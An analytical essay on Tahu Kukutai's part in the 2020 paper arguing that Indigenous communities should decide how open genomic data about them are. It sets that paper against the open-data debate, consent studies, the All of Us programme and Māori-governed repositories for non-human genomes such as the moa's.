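# Tahu Kukutai and the 2020 Paper on Indigenous Rights in Genomic Data

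## The paper, Kukutai's part in it and the call for open data that it answered

Tahu Kukutai is a Māori demographer at the University of Waikato in New Zealand. She is best known for her work on Indigenous data sovereignty, the claim that Indigenous Peoples have the right to govern data about their people, lands and resources. In April 2020 she and 30 co-authors, led by Maui Hudson of Waikato and Nanibaa' Garrison of the University of California, Los Angeles, published *Rights, interests and expectations* in the journal Nature Reviews Genetics. The paper covers genomic data, which are DNA sequences read from people, other species or environmental samples such as soil and water, together with the information recorded about them. They argued that Indigenous communities should decide how open the data that come from them are, and that unrestricted access should not be the default.

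The article is a Perspective, a journal's name for an argued opinion piece. It contains no experiment, survey or new data, and its authors say they drew on their own experience, the literature about Indigenous rights and general feedback. They wrote mainly about Indigenous Peoples in colonised, high-income countries, partly because those communities have had more chance to voice their concerns and partly because those countries generate most of the data. The article does not mention machine learning. The authors do not ask for Indigenous data to be closed. They write that communities' views range from open access to no access, and that they themselves are "not advocating for one position or another".

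Kukutai came to the subject from population statistics, not genetics. She took degrees in demography at Waikato and sociology at Stanford, then worked for 25 years on official datasets in New Zealand, Australia and the United States, according to *Brief of Evidence of Professor Tahu Kukutai* (Kukutai, 2025), her statement to the tribunal that hears Māori claims against the New Zealand government. She is a founding member of Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori Data Sovereignty Network, and of the Global Indigenous Data Alliance. New Zealand's national academy, Royal Society Te Apārangi, credits her with co-editing the first scholarly work to develop the concept of Indigenous data sovereignty (*2025 Te Rangi Hiroa Medal*, 2025).

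Kukutai is listed twelfth among the 2020 paper's 31 authors. Its statement of author contributions credits Rogena Sterling with researching data for the article, and Hudson, Garrison, Sterling and Stephanie Russo Carroll with writing it. Kukutai appears in two much longer lists, of those who contributed substantially to discussing the content and those who reviewed or edited the manuscript before submission. She therefore helped to shape the argument, but no sentence or proposal in the paper can safely be attributed to her alone. Her influence is easier to see in the references. To explain what the data sovereignty movement wants, the paper cites *Indigenous Data Sovereignty: Toward an Agenda*, a 2016 book that Ngā Pae o te Māramatanga's *Professor Tahu Kukutai FRSNZ* lists among those she co-edited.

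Kukutai's 2025 evidence is the better source for a statement that is hers alone, though it concerns official statistics on Māori women and not genomes. In it, she defines Māori data sovereignty as the inherent rights and interests of Māori in the collection, ownership and application of Māori data. She adds that this "does not preclude data sharing" with the government or non-Māori organisations, but it does require that Māori decide what to share, with whom and on what terms. This is close to the 2020 paper's position.

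### Open access, controlled access and why both exist

Under open access, anyone may download and use the data without asking. Under controlled access, users must apply, and a committee or community decides who may use the data and for what. Much of the disagreement is about secondary use, which means using data for a purpose other than the one they were collected for. For example, a person might give blood for a diabetes study, and years later a different team might use the sequence to study ancient migrations.

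In *Open Access Data Sharing in Genomic Research*, Pereira, Gibbs and McGuire (2014) describe how genomics began with a strong habit of openness and then partly retreated from it. At first, researchers protected participants by removing names and other identifying details from the data. In 2004 a group showed that as few as 30 to 80 single-letter variants can pick out one individual. Two years later the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set up a controlled-access database, dbGaP, which releases individual-level data only with a committee's approval. In 2013 another group identified people in an open database by comparing their Y-chromosome markers with those on a hobby genealogy website and filling in the rest from public records such as obituaries. Each discovery led to tighter access, and each time some scientists objected that the restrictions would slow research.

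Two sets of principles recur in the debate. The FAIR principles concern the condition of data, which should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A dataset can satisfy them even if researchers must apply for access. The CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) came from an Indigenous data sovereignty group within the Research Data Alliance, an international data-sharing body. The group intended researchers to apply CARE alongside FAIR so that they would also consider the people the data describe and the purposes the data serve.

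### The Fort Lauderdale Agreement

In January 2003 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, sponsored a two-day meeting in Fort Lauderdale, Florida. About 40 people came, including staff from large sequencing centres, scientists who used their sequences, database managers and journal editors. The Trust published their conclusions in *Sharing Data from Large-scale Biological Research Projects* (2003), usually called the Fort Lauderdale Agreement.

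The attendees at the Fort Lauderdale meeting took it for granted that published data are free for anyone to use. They had to settle how data should be shared before publication. An earlier agreement, the Bermuda Principles of 1996, had called for the rapid public release of assembled stretches of DNA at least 2,000 letters long. The attendees recommended extending this to all sequence data, including the raw output of the machines, and divided the responsibility among three parties. Funders should make free and unrestricted release a condition of their grants. Producers should release their data at once and, where feasible, publish an early description of the project that others can cite. Users should cite it and respect the producers' "legitimate interest" in publishing the first major analysis of the data.

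A laboratory that has spent years collecting samples wants to publish first, but once its data are public, a faster group can beat it. The attendees wrote that nobody could guarantee first publication without restrictions that would defeat the purpose of early release. They let anyone use the data, relied on etiquette to protect the producers' priority, and asked producers to accept occasional breaches as "a necessary risk".

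The three parties to the agreement do not include the people whose DNA is in the databases. The "source of the data" that users are told to cite is the laboratory. In 2020, Hudson, Kukutai and their co-authors mainly complained that the agreement recognises no rights or interests of the communities from which samples come, and contains no request to record where the samples originated. Both points are true of the agreement's text.

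### The case for unrestricted use

In January 2019 fifty scientists argued in Science that the courtesy of letting data producers publish first had become a barrier to research. In *Toward unrestricted use of public genomic data*, Amann, Baichoo and colleagues call the Fort Lauderdale text self-contradictory because it promises free use and then protects first publication. That seems a little harsh, since the 2003 meeting did say which of the two should take priority. Their stronger complaint is that institutes and research consortia then turned the courtesy into formal policy, putting data in public databases while forbidding others to analyse them. Some principal investigators wanted to keep exclusive rights even after they had published.

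Their recommendation rests on three principles:

- Public genomic data that have ethics approval for release should be open for unrestricted use, along with the associated metadata, except for sensitive human data to which further ethical restrictions may apply.
- Science advances through open competition under clear rules, and not through restrictions.
- Data producers should receive appropriate and transparent credit.

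Several practical arguments support this. Public repositories hold hundreds of thousands of datasets, and no comprehensive automated system tracks which ones their producers have already written up. A scientist who wants to mine thousands of datasets cannot write to thousands of laboratories for permission. Pooled analyses can also answer questions the original teams never considered, and outside groups may have better methods. Taxpayers have often paid for the work, too. In epidemiology, by contrast, the principal investigators of some of the best-known cohorts, such as the Nurses' Health Study, kept the data for themselves and their associates even after hundreds of publications.

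Some medical journals publish clinical trials only if the researchers pledge to share the raw data. When an outside team asked for the data from such trials, it obtained them for 46%. Amann and colleagues present this as a sign that resistance to sharing is fading. The figure probably helps their case more than they suggest, because it also shows how unreliable "available on request" can be, even when researchers have promised in advance to share.

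The argument most relevant to fairness is that open data lets more scientists in poorer settings take part in research. Sequencing is expensive, but researchers who cannot afford to generate data can still analyse someone else's. On this view, restrictions mainly protect well-funded laboratories. Amann and colleagues want to reward data producers in other ways, with permanent identifiers that track each dataset's reuse and career tracks that count data generation as an achievement in itself.

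They are more careful about sensitive human data than their title suggests. They accept that some restrictions may be appropriate for existing data. For future projects, they think explicit informed consent "can remove much of this obstacle" if researchers tell participants in advance about the risks and that their data will be used as openly as possible. They describe those risks as "often minimal".

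### What people choose when they understand the options

In May 2019 Science printed a reply to that claim about consent, a letter from the Australian law professor Dianne Nicol and 22 co-authors, most of them specialists in the ethics, law and social study of medical research. They called consent necessary but far from sufficient. They argued that institutions also have a duty to weigh the consequences of release, and that major funders, including the NIH at the time, required safeguards such as review by a data access committee. They added that only a little more than half of people choose open sharing once they understand their options, but only one of the two studies they cited supports that figure.

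*To share or not to share* (2011), a randomised trial by Amy McGuire and colleagues, enrolled 323 adults who were joining one of six genome studies at Baylor College of Medicine in Houston. It assigned each of them at random to one of three consent forms. According to a review of this literature, *Research participants’ perceptions and views on consent for biobank research*, the traditional form asked for consent to public release and offered no alternative, the binary form offered public release or no release, and the tiered form added restricted release. The researchers later explained all three forms to every participant and let them choose again.

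| Choice | Before the explanation | After it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public release | 83.9% | 53.1% |
| Restricted release | not reported separately | 33.1% |
| No sharing | not reported separately | 13.7% |

Part of the fall from 84% to 53% must come from people getting the choice they would have made at the outset, because 213 of the 323 had started with a form that offered no restricted option. Some of it may also come from people becoming afraid once they understood what was involved, but only one participant declined to join a genome study because of concerns about data sharing.

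The other citation is to *Motivations for data sharing* (2019), for which Shah, Coathup and colleagues surveyed participants in a European diabetes project. Of 1,082 people approached in four countries, 855 replied. When asked about data stripped of identifying details, 42% said it was important for them to decide what types of data researchers share, and 43% said the same about deciding who receives the data. Shah and colleagues did not ask people to choose between open and controlled access, so the survey cannot show that about half prefer open access. The survey is more useful on who gets the data, since a companion paper reported that 90% were happy to share with universities and 56% with commercial companies.

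McGuire has drawn nearly the opposite lesson from the 53%. She, Pereira and their colleagues point out that a majority of informed participants still chose open access, and argue that a general policy of restriction fails to respect them. They also describe a cancer biobank in Texas that offered open release as an option, to which 122 of 194 participants agreed. When 37 of those 122 attended a session explaining what open release meant, 14 changed their minds. Four of the remaining 23 did not show adequate understanding, so the biobank could release the data of 19 people. They conclude that compulsory openness and blanket restriction are both mistakes, and that people should have the choice.

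Other surveys had similar results, though they asked different questions. *Attitudes of Longitudinal Study Participants and Members of the Public Towards Data* surveyed 1,510 people, mostly members of two long-running British studies. Of these, 39% thought a single consent at the start was enough, 41.7% wanted researchers to ask them every time, and only 5.4% saw no need to be asked at all. In *Public attitudes towards genomic data sharing*, a survey in one Canadian province, 525 of 697 respondents agreed to have their genomic and clinical information released only into restricted scientific databases.

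So the letter is right on its main point, despite its loose citation. Explicit consent would open some human data, though a large minority would still refuse. The evidence is less informative about Indigenous communities. Shah and colleagues surveyed only people of white European descent. According to Pereira and colleagues, participants in the Houston trial and the Texas biobank were mostly quite ill, very trusting of their doctors and keen to take part in research, and they would expect more variation in other populations. Participants in all of these studies also answered as individuals about their own data, whereas the 2020 paper is about decisions that a community makes together.

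### Does openness spread power or concentrate it?

Nicol and her co-authors also objected that talk of openness suggests it no longer matters who has money and influence once data are public. They were especially worried about companies, which do not answer to the public.

The open-data group replied in the same issue. They agreed that public release can shift benefits and burdens between populations, that someone should monitor this closely, and that the best arrangement for personal data may vary from case to case. But they said they had been writing about all genomic data, many or most of which involve no personal information. For example, they thought data from publicly funded environmental sequencing should become available soon after it is generated. They also disagreed with their critics about power. They argued that companies gain from hoarding data, so more openness would usually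 reduce those companies' power and distribute the benefits of science more widely.

Neither letter offers measurements on this point, but both describe something real. Publishing a dataset removes the advantage of exclusive access, but not the advantage of having more computers, analysts and lawyers, which it may well increase. In the original article, Amann and colleagues expect open data to help scientists in poor settings. They also observe that outsiders may now be better placed to publish first, and that data producers in international science commonly have fewer resources than the outsiders who exploit their data. The same researcher in a poor country can therefore gain as a user of other people's data and lose as a producer. Amann and colleagues propose proper credit as the remedy, which is reasonable for scientists, whose careers depend on credit, but does much less for the people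 who gave the samples.

### Where the two papers meet

Amann and colleagues do not mention Indigenous Peoples. They were arguing against other scientists who wanted to keep control of data they had already made public, so it would be wrong to read their article as a rejection of Indigenous claims. A reader could consistently accept most of both papers, believing that a laboratory has no right to restrict public data and that a community should have a say before the data become public. The title of the 2019 article refers to unrestricted *use* of public data, while the title of the 2020 paper refers to unrestricted *access*.

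The 2020 paper and the 2019 call for open data conflict on three points, one of which is who decides whether data can be released. The 2019 principles apply to data with ethics approval for release, which leaves that decision to institutions and their review boards. Hudson, Kukutai and their co-authors cite the 2019 article on this point and respond that ethics committees should not be the only judges of how others may use Indigenous samples and data.

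The two sides disagree more sharply about non-human data. The open-data group considers environmental sequences the easy case because no person's privacy is at stake. The 2020 paper extends a community's interest to data about its lands, species and waters, so removing personal information does not remove the community's claim.

The Nagoya Protocol is an international agreement on sharing the benefits from genetic resources. In 2019 governments were discussing whether to extend such rules from physical samples to sequence data. Amann and colleagues cite those talks as a reason to protect public data from new restrictions. The 2020 paper describes the same possible extension as something Indigenous communities and poorer countries expect, because it could bring them a share of what others earn from the data.

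## The paper's case that communities should decide how open their data are

Hudson, Kukutai and their co-authors argue that Indigenous communities carry substantial risk from genomic research and see few of its benefits, even though benefits are the usual ethical justification for open access. A study of ancestry can contradict a people's account of its origins or weaken its claim to land, and this affects everyone in the group, including those who never gave a sample. Many projects also have no clear path to any tangible benefit for the community.

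Researchers usually rely on individual consent to manage the risks. The authors object that neither researchers nor participants can foresee every later use of a sample. The best-known example is the Havasupai case, which Garrison, the paper's second author, wrote about in a 2013 article. In the early 1990s, researchers at Arizona State University took blood from members of the Havasupai Tribe, who live in the Grand Canyon and have high rates of diabetes. The donors understood that the research was about diabetes, although the consent form referred more broadly to behavioural and medical disorders. Scientists later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration, and the migration work contradicted the tribe's belief that its people originated in the canyon. The tribe sued, and in 2010 the university's governing board agreed to pay 41 members $700,000 and return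 the remaining blood. Because the two sides settled, no court decided whether the consent form was broad enough. Better anonymity would not have solved the problem, since the tribe objected mainly to what the researchers had studied.

Ethics committees are the other common safeguard. According to the authors, these committees largely lack Indigenous members, often fail to support Indigenous control of research, and struggle with open access and secondary use. The authors want communities to decide alongside the committees.

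The argument so far would apply to almost any genomic research, but the next step is specific to open access. If anyone can download the data, later users don't need to consult the community, which then loses its chance to prevent a harmful use or negotiate a share of the gains. This seems to be the strongest part of the argument, because it holds even if every user is honest and competent. But it supports controlled access only where the community has a role in controlling it. The authors cite dbGaP and the UK Biobank as precedents for restricted access, but the committees there check whether a project fits the participants' consent, not whether a community agrees.

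Funders also expect open data to serve the public, but the authors warn against assuming that the public and Indigenous Peoples have the same interests. They add that public data often end up with private companies. They think a difficult history with genomics has probably made Indigenous communities less willing to take part, which leaves them under-represented in the data. They also blame a lack of funding, local resources and infrastructure, so by their account, more control over data would close only part of the gap in representation.

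The paper's case also rests on a claim of right, which would stand even if open data benefited everyone equally. Article 31 of the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) recognises a right to "maintain, control, protect and develop" cultural heritage, including human and genetic resources. The Declaration is not a treaty, so it does not bind governments by itself, and Article 31 does not mention data. Someone who thinks a DNA sequence is information about a resource, rather than a resource itself, could accept the article and still reject the paper's conclusion.

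The authors favor neither open nor closed data, but they argue that communities should decide how open their own data are. In a blog post about the paper, *Indigenous perspectives on unrestricted access to genomic data*, Hudson writes more bluntly that an open approach "is not equitable".

### Dynamic and collective consent

The authors recommend two changes to consent. One, dynamic consent, lets participants update their choices over time. Someone who agreed to a diabetes study could refuse the use of their data in a migration study ten years later. This helps with unforeseen uses, but each participant still decides alone.

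Under collective consent, a community's governing body decides as well as the individual, often through a memorandum of understanding that sets out what the researchers may do. In a literature review, *Cultural, ethical, legal, and social considerations in genomics research with Indigenous Peoples*, Cohen, McWhirter and colleagues (2026) recommend that researchers obtain collective consent before they approach individuals or a national ethics committee. Individuals can still refuse after the community has agreed. Collective consent addresses risks that the whole group shares, but a memorandum signed once can go out of date, just as a consent form can. Collective consent therefore needs something like the dynamic element, and the 2020 paper recommends a continuing process for deciding on secondary uses.

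Some evidence suggests that Indigenous participants care more than others about renewed consent. Cohen and colleagues cite a study in which Native Hawaiians were significantly more likely than non-Hawaiians to require consent for secondary use of their samples.

### What researchers would have to do

The recommendations follow three principles. Building trust means that communities decide whether their data are public or available on request. Enhancing accountability means that researchers disclose the provenance of samples and data (the record of where they came from and under what permissions) and keep it attached to the data. Improving equity means that communities receive credit and, where appropriate, a share of the benefits. The most concrete actions, in roughly the order of a project, are these:

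| Stage | What researchers should do | Principle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | Discuss aims, data access and later uses with the appropriate community body | Trust |
| Setting the access level | Let the community determine it | Trust |
| Before analysis | Have a way to remove the community's data from the dataset | Accountability |
| Secondary use | Follow an agreed process, with a potential community veto | Accountability |
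| Publication | State the origin of the samples, the community's support and how the data are governed | Accountability |
| Commercial use | Make a formal benefit-sharing agreement | Equity |

A community can remove its data only before analysis, and an individual can withdraw from future uses, but the authors propose nothing for existing results or models that have already been trained. They also want studies to have equal explanatory power for Indigenous communities, which would be expensive because researchers would have to recruit far more people from a small group than its share of the population.

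A supporter of open science would probably object most to the recommendation that communities take part in reviewing publications. The authors want this review to cover how a paper names the community and whether its interpretations are biased. They do not say what should happen if the community and the researchers disagree about a finding.

The authors use the case of the San, Indigenous peoples of southern Africa, to illustrate why communities distrust genomics. San communities complained that genome researchers had misrepresented them, shown no respect for their leaders and published disparaging inferences. San leaders in South Africa responded with a code of research ethics that requires respect, honesty, fairness, care and due process. The paper also reports that the Wellcome Sanger Institute, a large British sequencing centre, was challenged over its role in creating a commercial array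 from San samples without appropriate benefit-sharing agreements. An array is a chip that tests DNA for many known variants at once. The paper does not mention that the institute denied wrongdoing.

In both the Havasupai case and the Sanger dispute, the researchers already held the samples, and the complaint was that they or their colleagues had gone beyond what the donors had agreed to. Neither arose from open data. The cases are good evidence that consent forms and ethics committees can fail and that communities need written agreements, but weaker evidence that unrestricted downloading causes harm. The paper offers no detailed case of such harm.

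### The mānuka study

The paper's example of good practice concerns a published genetic study of mānuka, a New Zealand tree whose nectar makes valuable honey. The researchers used the offspring of a cross between trees collected within the ancestral boundaries of Ngāti Porou, a Māori tribe. They report that Victor Goldsmith of Ngati Porou Miere Ltd, representing the tribe, approved the use of the material. They put the data in a controlled-access repository in New Zealand, and a separate article explains why.

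Anyone who wants to reuse these data can learn where the trees came from, who approved the work and whom to ask. To provide this, the researchers had to take time for consultation, add a sentence to the article and choose a different database. Readers cannot tell from the sentence how the tribe reached its decision or whether it will share in any profits. The sentence records approval only for the use of plant material, so later requests for the data depend on the repository's own procedure. *Miere* is the Māori word for honey, and a tribal honey company is a sensible body to ask about mānuka but a much less obvious choice for human genomes.

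### All of Us and the demand for Tribal consent

The paper's most prominent American example is All of Us, an NIH programme to collect health and genetic data from at least one million people. In 2019 the National Congress of American Indians, which represents Tribal governments, called on the NIH to develop a process for obtaining each Tribal nation's consent before collecting data and specimens from its members. It also wanted Tribes to oversee any data identified as coming from their citizens. The National Indian Health Board made the same demand in a resolution, and added that researchers should not use any Native participants' data until the programme adopted safeguards that Tribes had developed and approved.

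They got part of what they asked for. According to the All of Us Research Program's *2023 Tribal Consultation Report*, the programme committed in 2021 not to recruit on Tribal land without permission, and not to tell researchers which Tribe a participant belonged to without that Tribe's agreement. When the programme opened its database in May 2020, it left out everyone who identified as American Indian or Alaska Native. It later planned to add them, but delayed doing so after two Tribal advisory committees objected in 2022.

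The programme held another consultation in September 2023, and no elected Tribal leader attended. It received two letters, one from a Tribe's elected leader and one from an inter-Tribal organisation. USET SPF (2023), which represents Tribes in the south and east of the country, credited the NIH with acting on several requests but said it had not yet fully addressed community protections and Tribal sovereignty. The programme added Native members to its oversight boards, drafted a policy against identifying participants or their Tribes, and planned to release the data in late 2024.

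Researchers can now use those data. The All of Us Research Program's *Working with All of Us data*, a guide for researchers, describes the release as a way to honour participants' wish to help their communities. It also states that the programme has no formal partnership with any Tribe that would allow recruitment on Tribal land, and that getting approval from every Tribe before enrolment was not feasible. The programme therefore accepted individual consent as sufficient, which the 2019 resolution had opposed.

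Whether outside studies can use the physical samples is still undecided. By August 2025 the programme held more than 23,000 samples from Native participants, according to Denny and Schully (2025), in *Accelerating Discovery Through Partnered Research Studies with All of Us*. They planned to exclude Native blood samples from the first round of outside studies until Tribal leaders and communities had given feedback. NIH invited Tribal leaders to an August 17, 2026 consultation on including the samples, with written comments due a month later.

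These numbers complicate the claim that mistrust keeps people away. Native participants supplied nearly 4% of the programme's roughly 609,000 samples, and about 3% of Americans identified as American Indian or Alaska Native, alone or with another race, in the 2020 census. Individuals evidently joined without their Tribes' approval. But the programme does not verify Tribal enrolment, and its category includes people of Central and South American Indigenous descent. According to its guide, early comparisons also found that these participants differed substantially from Tribes living on their own land in income, access to health care and other respects. So although the programme has recruited many Native individuals, its data still represent Tribal communities poorly.

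### Who can decide for a group?

The philosopher Eric Juengst raised a basic objection to group permission in *Groups as Gatekeepers to Genomic Research* (1998). He was writing during the dispute over the Human Genome Diversity Project, which, according to *Indigenous Peoples’ human genomic sovereignty*, had proposed to study genetic material from 400 to 500 isolated and culturally distinct groups. Juengst argued that population geneticists actually study breeding populations, which nobody can identify before the research begins and which have no leaders or moral standing of their own. Scientists could ask a tribe or ethnic group instead, but its permission would not protect it, because relatives elsewhere might take part and the findings would apply to the group as well as to them. Naming the group in the study could also expose it to stigma. Juengst concluded that individuals may have to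 protect the groups they care about, and that scientists should warn them about this.

The best reply to the first part is that a Tribe has authority as a government, whether or not it is a genetic unit. The United States recognises 574 Tribes as governments with their own citizens, and a government can make rules about research for the same reasons it can make other rules. This reply is less useful for communities without recognised institutions, or for people who belong to several communities.

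Letting communities decide is also difficult when their members live elsewhere. Beans, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *A workshop considering genetic research and data collection*, report that about 71% of Tribal citizens in the United States live outside Tribal lands, where it is unclear who should approve research. They invited specialists in law, genetics, health care and Tribal research to three online sessions in March and April 2021, and 36 people attended at least one. Four of the organisers' co-authors, including Garrison, had also co-written the 2020 paper, so the workshop is not an independent test of it.

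The attendees agreed with Juengst that a few participants could compromise a whole group's information, and that scientists can draw inferences about one group from the DNA of another with a shared history. Juengst took this as a reason to doubt that group permission protects anyone, but the attendees concluded that Tribes should protect their citizens wherever they live and cooperate with other Indigenous Peoples across borders. They suggested agreements with organisations that serve urban Native people, data trusts with governing boards, and NIH intervention when researchers collect data without Tribal approval.

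One attendee proposed that Tribal councils take an official position on a study and share it with members in cities, who would then decide for themselves. This largely meets Juengst's objection, since it informs individuals about the group's interests without giving anyone a veto over their decisions. The proposal is weaker than what the 2020 paper calls for. The paper acknowledges that people within a community disagree about access, but gives no rule for a member who wants to share data that the community wants to restrict.

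### Is inclusion the right aim?

Other critics think the paper concedes too much to genomics. It puts "greater diversity and inclusion" at the centre of its diagram of the three principles, and so treats wider Indigenous participation as a good thing. *Rethinking the genomic diversity problem* (2025), an article in the Annual Review of Genomics and Human Genetics, is subtitled "Rejecting inclusion in defense of Indigenous sovereignty".

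Money is one reason to doubt the value of inclusion. A few months after the 2020 paper, its co-author Keolu Fox published *The Illusion of Inclusion* (Fox, 2020), an article on All of Us. It describes human sequence data as a top global commodity and notes that in 2018 the testing company 23andMe sold the drug company GlaxoSmithKline access to data from about 5 million people for $300 million, or about $60 a person. An abstract for a talk hosted by the GoldLab Foundation says that the promised medical benefits have yet to reach underserved Tribal communities, while researchers keep recruiting there. *The Articulation of Genomics, Mestizaje, and Indigenous Identities in Chile* criticises efforts to diversify genomics that use the language of reciprocity and justice but leave colonial power structures in place. If these critics are right, better consultation could simply make it easier to extract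 data.

The 2020 paper allows a community to choose no access at all. Beans and colleagues likewise accept that staying out of genomic research may be the best decision for some Tribes. But Cohen and colleagues point out that limited knowledge of Indigenous genomic variation makes some diseases harder to detect and treat. They also describe research with Ngāti Porou that identified genetic variants contributing to gout. The research improved treatment, let Māori patients eat traditional foods without fear of an attack, and reduced the stigma of a condition that people had blamed on lifestyle.

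This objection does expose a tension between the paper's two arguments. The first is that communities have a right to decide how open their data are, and that right wouldn't depend on whether they chose to share. The second, addressed to scientists, is that sharing power with communities will make genomic data more diverse. If most communities refused to share their data, the second argument would fail, but the first would still hold.

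### How far practice has moved

The 2020 paper reports no test of its recommendations, and later literature has not tested them either. Cohen and colleagues reviewed 186 papers published between January 1997 and May 2024, selected from 13,657 records in four databases. Of these papers, 67% discuss social questions such as collective decision-making, 49% ethical questions such as consent and data sharing, 38% cultural questions and 26% legal questions. These figures measure what scholars write about, which may differ a good deal from what laboratories do. The review covers only papers in English, and 117 of the 186 concern the United States, Australia, New Zealand or Canada, so it provides little evidence on whether an argument about colonised, high-income countries applies elsewhere.

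Some institutions have changed their rules. Arizona's public universities have had a Tribal consultation policy since 2018. *Partnership for Native American Cancer Prevention*, an account of a research and outreach programme there, explains that Tribal authority over research covers aggregate figures and data without names. In 2022 the NIH issued guidance that acknowledges Indigenous data sovereignty. Canadian health research guidelines have promoted "DNA on loan", under which samples still belong to the person or community and researchers only look after them.

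Yet Cohen and colleagues also report that major funders still promote open models and that NIH policy expects researchers to obtain broad consent, often against communities' preferences. Formal ways for a community to govern its data vary widely and are sometimes absent. Benefit-sharing agreements remain uncommon, although researchers described a workable model in 1998, an agreement on royalties from genetic research drafted with an Apache community review board. The university would first deduct 10% for costs. The tribe, the university and the investigators would each get 30% of the rest, and the last 10% would be held in reserve. The tribe would therefore receive 27% of the total, which the board earmarked for tribal members' health and education.

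## Kukutai's later work on other species' genomes and genealogical data

In August 2024 Kukutai and Amanda Black, a professor at Lincoln University in New Zealand, addressed the non-human side of the 2020 argument in *CARE-ing for Indigenous nonhuman genomic data*, a commentary for the journal Science. Kukutai and Black (2024) argue that species important to Indigenous communities deserve the kind of data governance that communities have begun to set up for human genomes. They base this on whakapapa, the Māori genealogy that links people to ancestors, places and other species. On this view moa, the extinct flightless birds of New Zealand, are kin to Māori, as the buffalo is to the Lakota. A moa genome is also a taonga, a treasured thing over which the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi upholds Māori authority.

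### The little bush moa

In May 2024, Edwards, Cloutier and colleagues published a draft genome of the little bush moa, a bird slightly larger than a turkey, in *A nuclear genome assembly of an extinct flightless bird*. The DNA came from one toe bone in the Royal Ontario Museum in Toronto. All they knew about the bone's origin was that it came from a cave on New Zealand's South Island. They compared its mitochondrial DNA with 263 other moa samples and found that it matched birds from Tākaka and Punakaiki, in the north of the island. They hoped this would help identify the community with a claim to the bone.

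They deposited the genome in the Aotearoa Genomic Data Repository, where kaitiaki, the guardians responsible for a taonga on behalf of a Māori community, decide who gets access. But the genome is also in GenBank, a public American database where anyone can download it. Kukutai and Black conclude that Indigenous control is "often illusory, even when scientists are acting with good intent".

The little bush moa genome was almost certainly deposited in GenBank before it went into the Māori-governed repository. Scoop's *Researchers Make The Case For Extending Indigenous Data Sovereignty In Science*, a press release about the commentary, gives the reverse order. But in expert comments published with Scimex's *Little bush moa genome shines a light on NZ's extinct native birds*, Nic Rawlence of the University of Otago said the genome had been freely available since 2018, and Gillian Gibb of Massey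 University said a draft first appeared in a 2019 study. The repository had been running for only about eighteen months when its developers described it in 2023.

The repository did not exist when the genome became public, and depositing a copy there years later could not restrict the one already public. The press release instead makes it sound as though the scientists granted control and then undermined it. Another of the experts, Paul Scofield of Canterbury Museum, said the deposit ensured that the knowledge would remain in New Zealand, which is hard to reconcile with the GenBank copy. The order of events doesn't fully explain why the data are open, because Edwards and his colleagues also put additional datasets from their analysis in Dryad, another public repository.

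### How the repository decides

*Aotearoa genomic data repository* (Te Aika, Liggins and colleagues, 2023) explains how the system works. The repository accepts only non-human data from samples that originated in New Zealand. A scientist who deposits data must name the kaitiaki group, supply a contact and state whether Māori gave written consent. Anyone can then search the catalogue and read a description of the project, but must apply to get the data.

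The application form asks what consultation the researcher has done with Māori, what risks and benefits the work carries for them, whether it involves recombinant DNA and whether anyone expects to claim intellectual property. Staff check that the answers are complete and send them to the kaitiaki, who decide by their own criteria. A successful applicant then accepts conditions, which can differ for each request. A typical set includes these:

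- Access lasts 12 months, after which the researcher must delete every copy or ask for an extension.
- The researcher may not share the data or deposit them in any other archive.
- The researcher must report changes to the project before making them.
- If a commercial opportunity arises, the researcher must offer the kaitiaki a chance to benefit or become partners.

By 2023 the repository hosted 28 projects and had received 15 requests. Kaitiaki had approved eight, rejected four and were still considering three. The four rejected applicants had not explained their plans sufficiently, even after staff asked for more detail. Decisions took days to weeks, partly because the kaitiaki are volunteers. These figures partly support Black's comment in the press release that Māori data sovereignty "doesn't mean data gets locked away". But there were few requests, and the count leaves out anyone who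 saw the form and decided to use other data.

Kukutai and Black give mānuka and kākāpō as examples. Government scientists reported the first mānuka genome in 2019, using samples from the lands of Rangitāne o Manawatū. (The tribe and dataset are different from those in the Ngāti Porou study that the 2020 paper praised.) As with the moa, the scientists consulted the tribe only after the work, though apparently before anyone had released the genome. They and the tribe agreed that the sequence should not be freely available. A contact for Rangitāne now passes on the tribe's decision on each request for the sequence.

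The kākāpō is a flightless parrot, and 252 were alive when Te Aika and colleagues wrote. New Zealand's Department of Conservation has sequenced a large share of them. The repository's "apply" button for these genomes leads to the department's website. The department handles applications in partnership with Te Rūnanga o Ngāi Tahu, which represents the Ngāi Tahu tribe. Kukutai and Black write that kaitiaki alone decide who can see such datasets, but for kākāpō the government shares the decision.

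### Should environmental sequences be open?

Kukutai and Black see more at stake in environmental sequences than the 2019 open-data group did. They point out that environmental sampling on Indigenous lands is growing in frequency and scale, and that the data could be a "bioprospecting goldmine", meaning a source of commercially useful biological information released without the community's involvement.

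Some New Zealand scientists now accept that even microbes can fall under Māori guardianship. *A genus in the bacterial phylum Aquificota appears to be endemic* put microbial genomes reconstructed from New Zealand samples in the Māori-governed repository for this reason, while other sequences it used are in open databases. *Non-invasive real-time genomic monitoring of the critically endangered kākāpō* similarly makes its raw environmental DNA sequences open, but anyone who wants the genomes of the bird population must apply to a committee of the department and Ngāi Tahu. The open files presumably contain some kākāpō DNA, since the environmental sampling was meant to monitor kākāpō, so this division looks more like a workable compromise than a principle about which data are sensitive.

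The best argument for openness is still that a large study would need so many permissions. Guardians can take weeks over each request, and a ban on redepositing data makes it hard to build a shared reference collection. Kukutai and Black don't answer this argument; they call the rationale for data sharing "well traversed" and move on to its drawbacks. The open-data group's point about privacy does not settle whether a tribe should have a say when someone develops a product from a plant on its land.

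One could accept the tribe's claim to a share of the money but reject its claim to control access. Companies could pay a share of what they earn from sequences while the sequences stay open. Governments have been trying to build a system like this.

### The biodiversity treaty and the Cali Fund

The Convention on Biological Diversity and its Nagoya Protocol recognise Indigenous rights in the genetic resources of plants, non-human animals and microorganisms, but they do not cover human genomes. Kukutai and Black write that even for other species, high transaction costs, legal uncertainty and a narrow definition of benefits have limited what Indigenous peoples gain from the protocol. The United States, where GenBank is based, has not ratified the convention.

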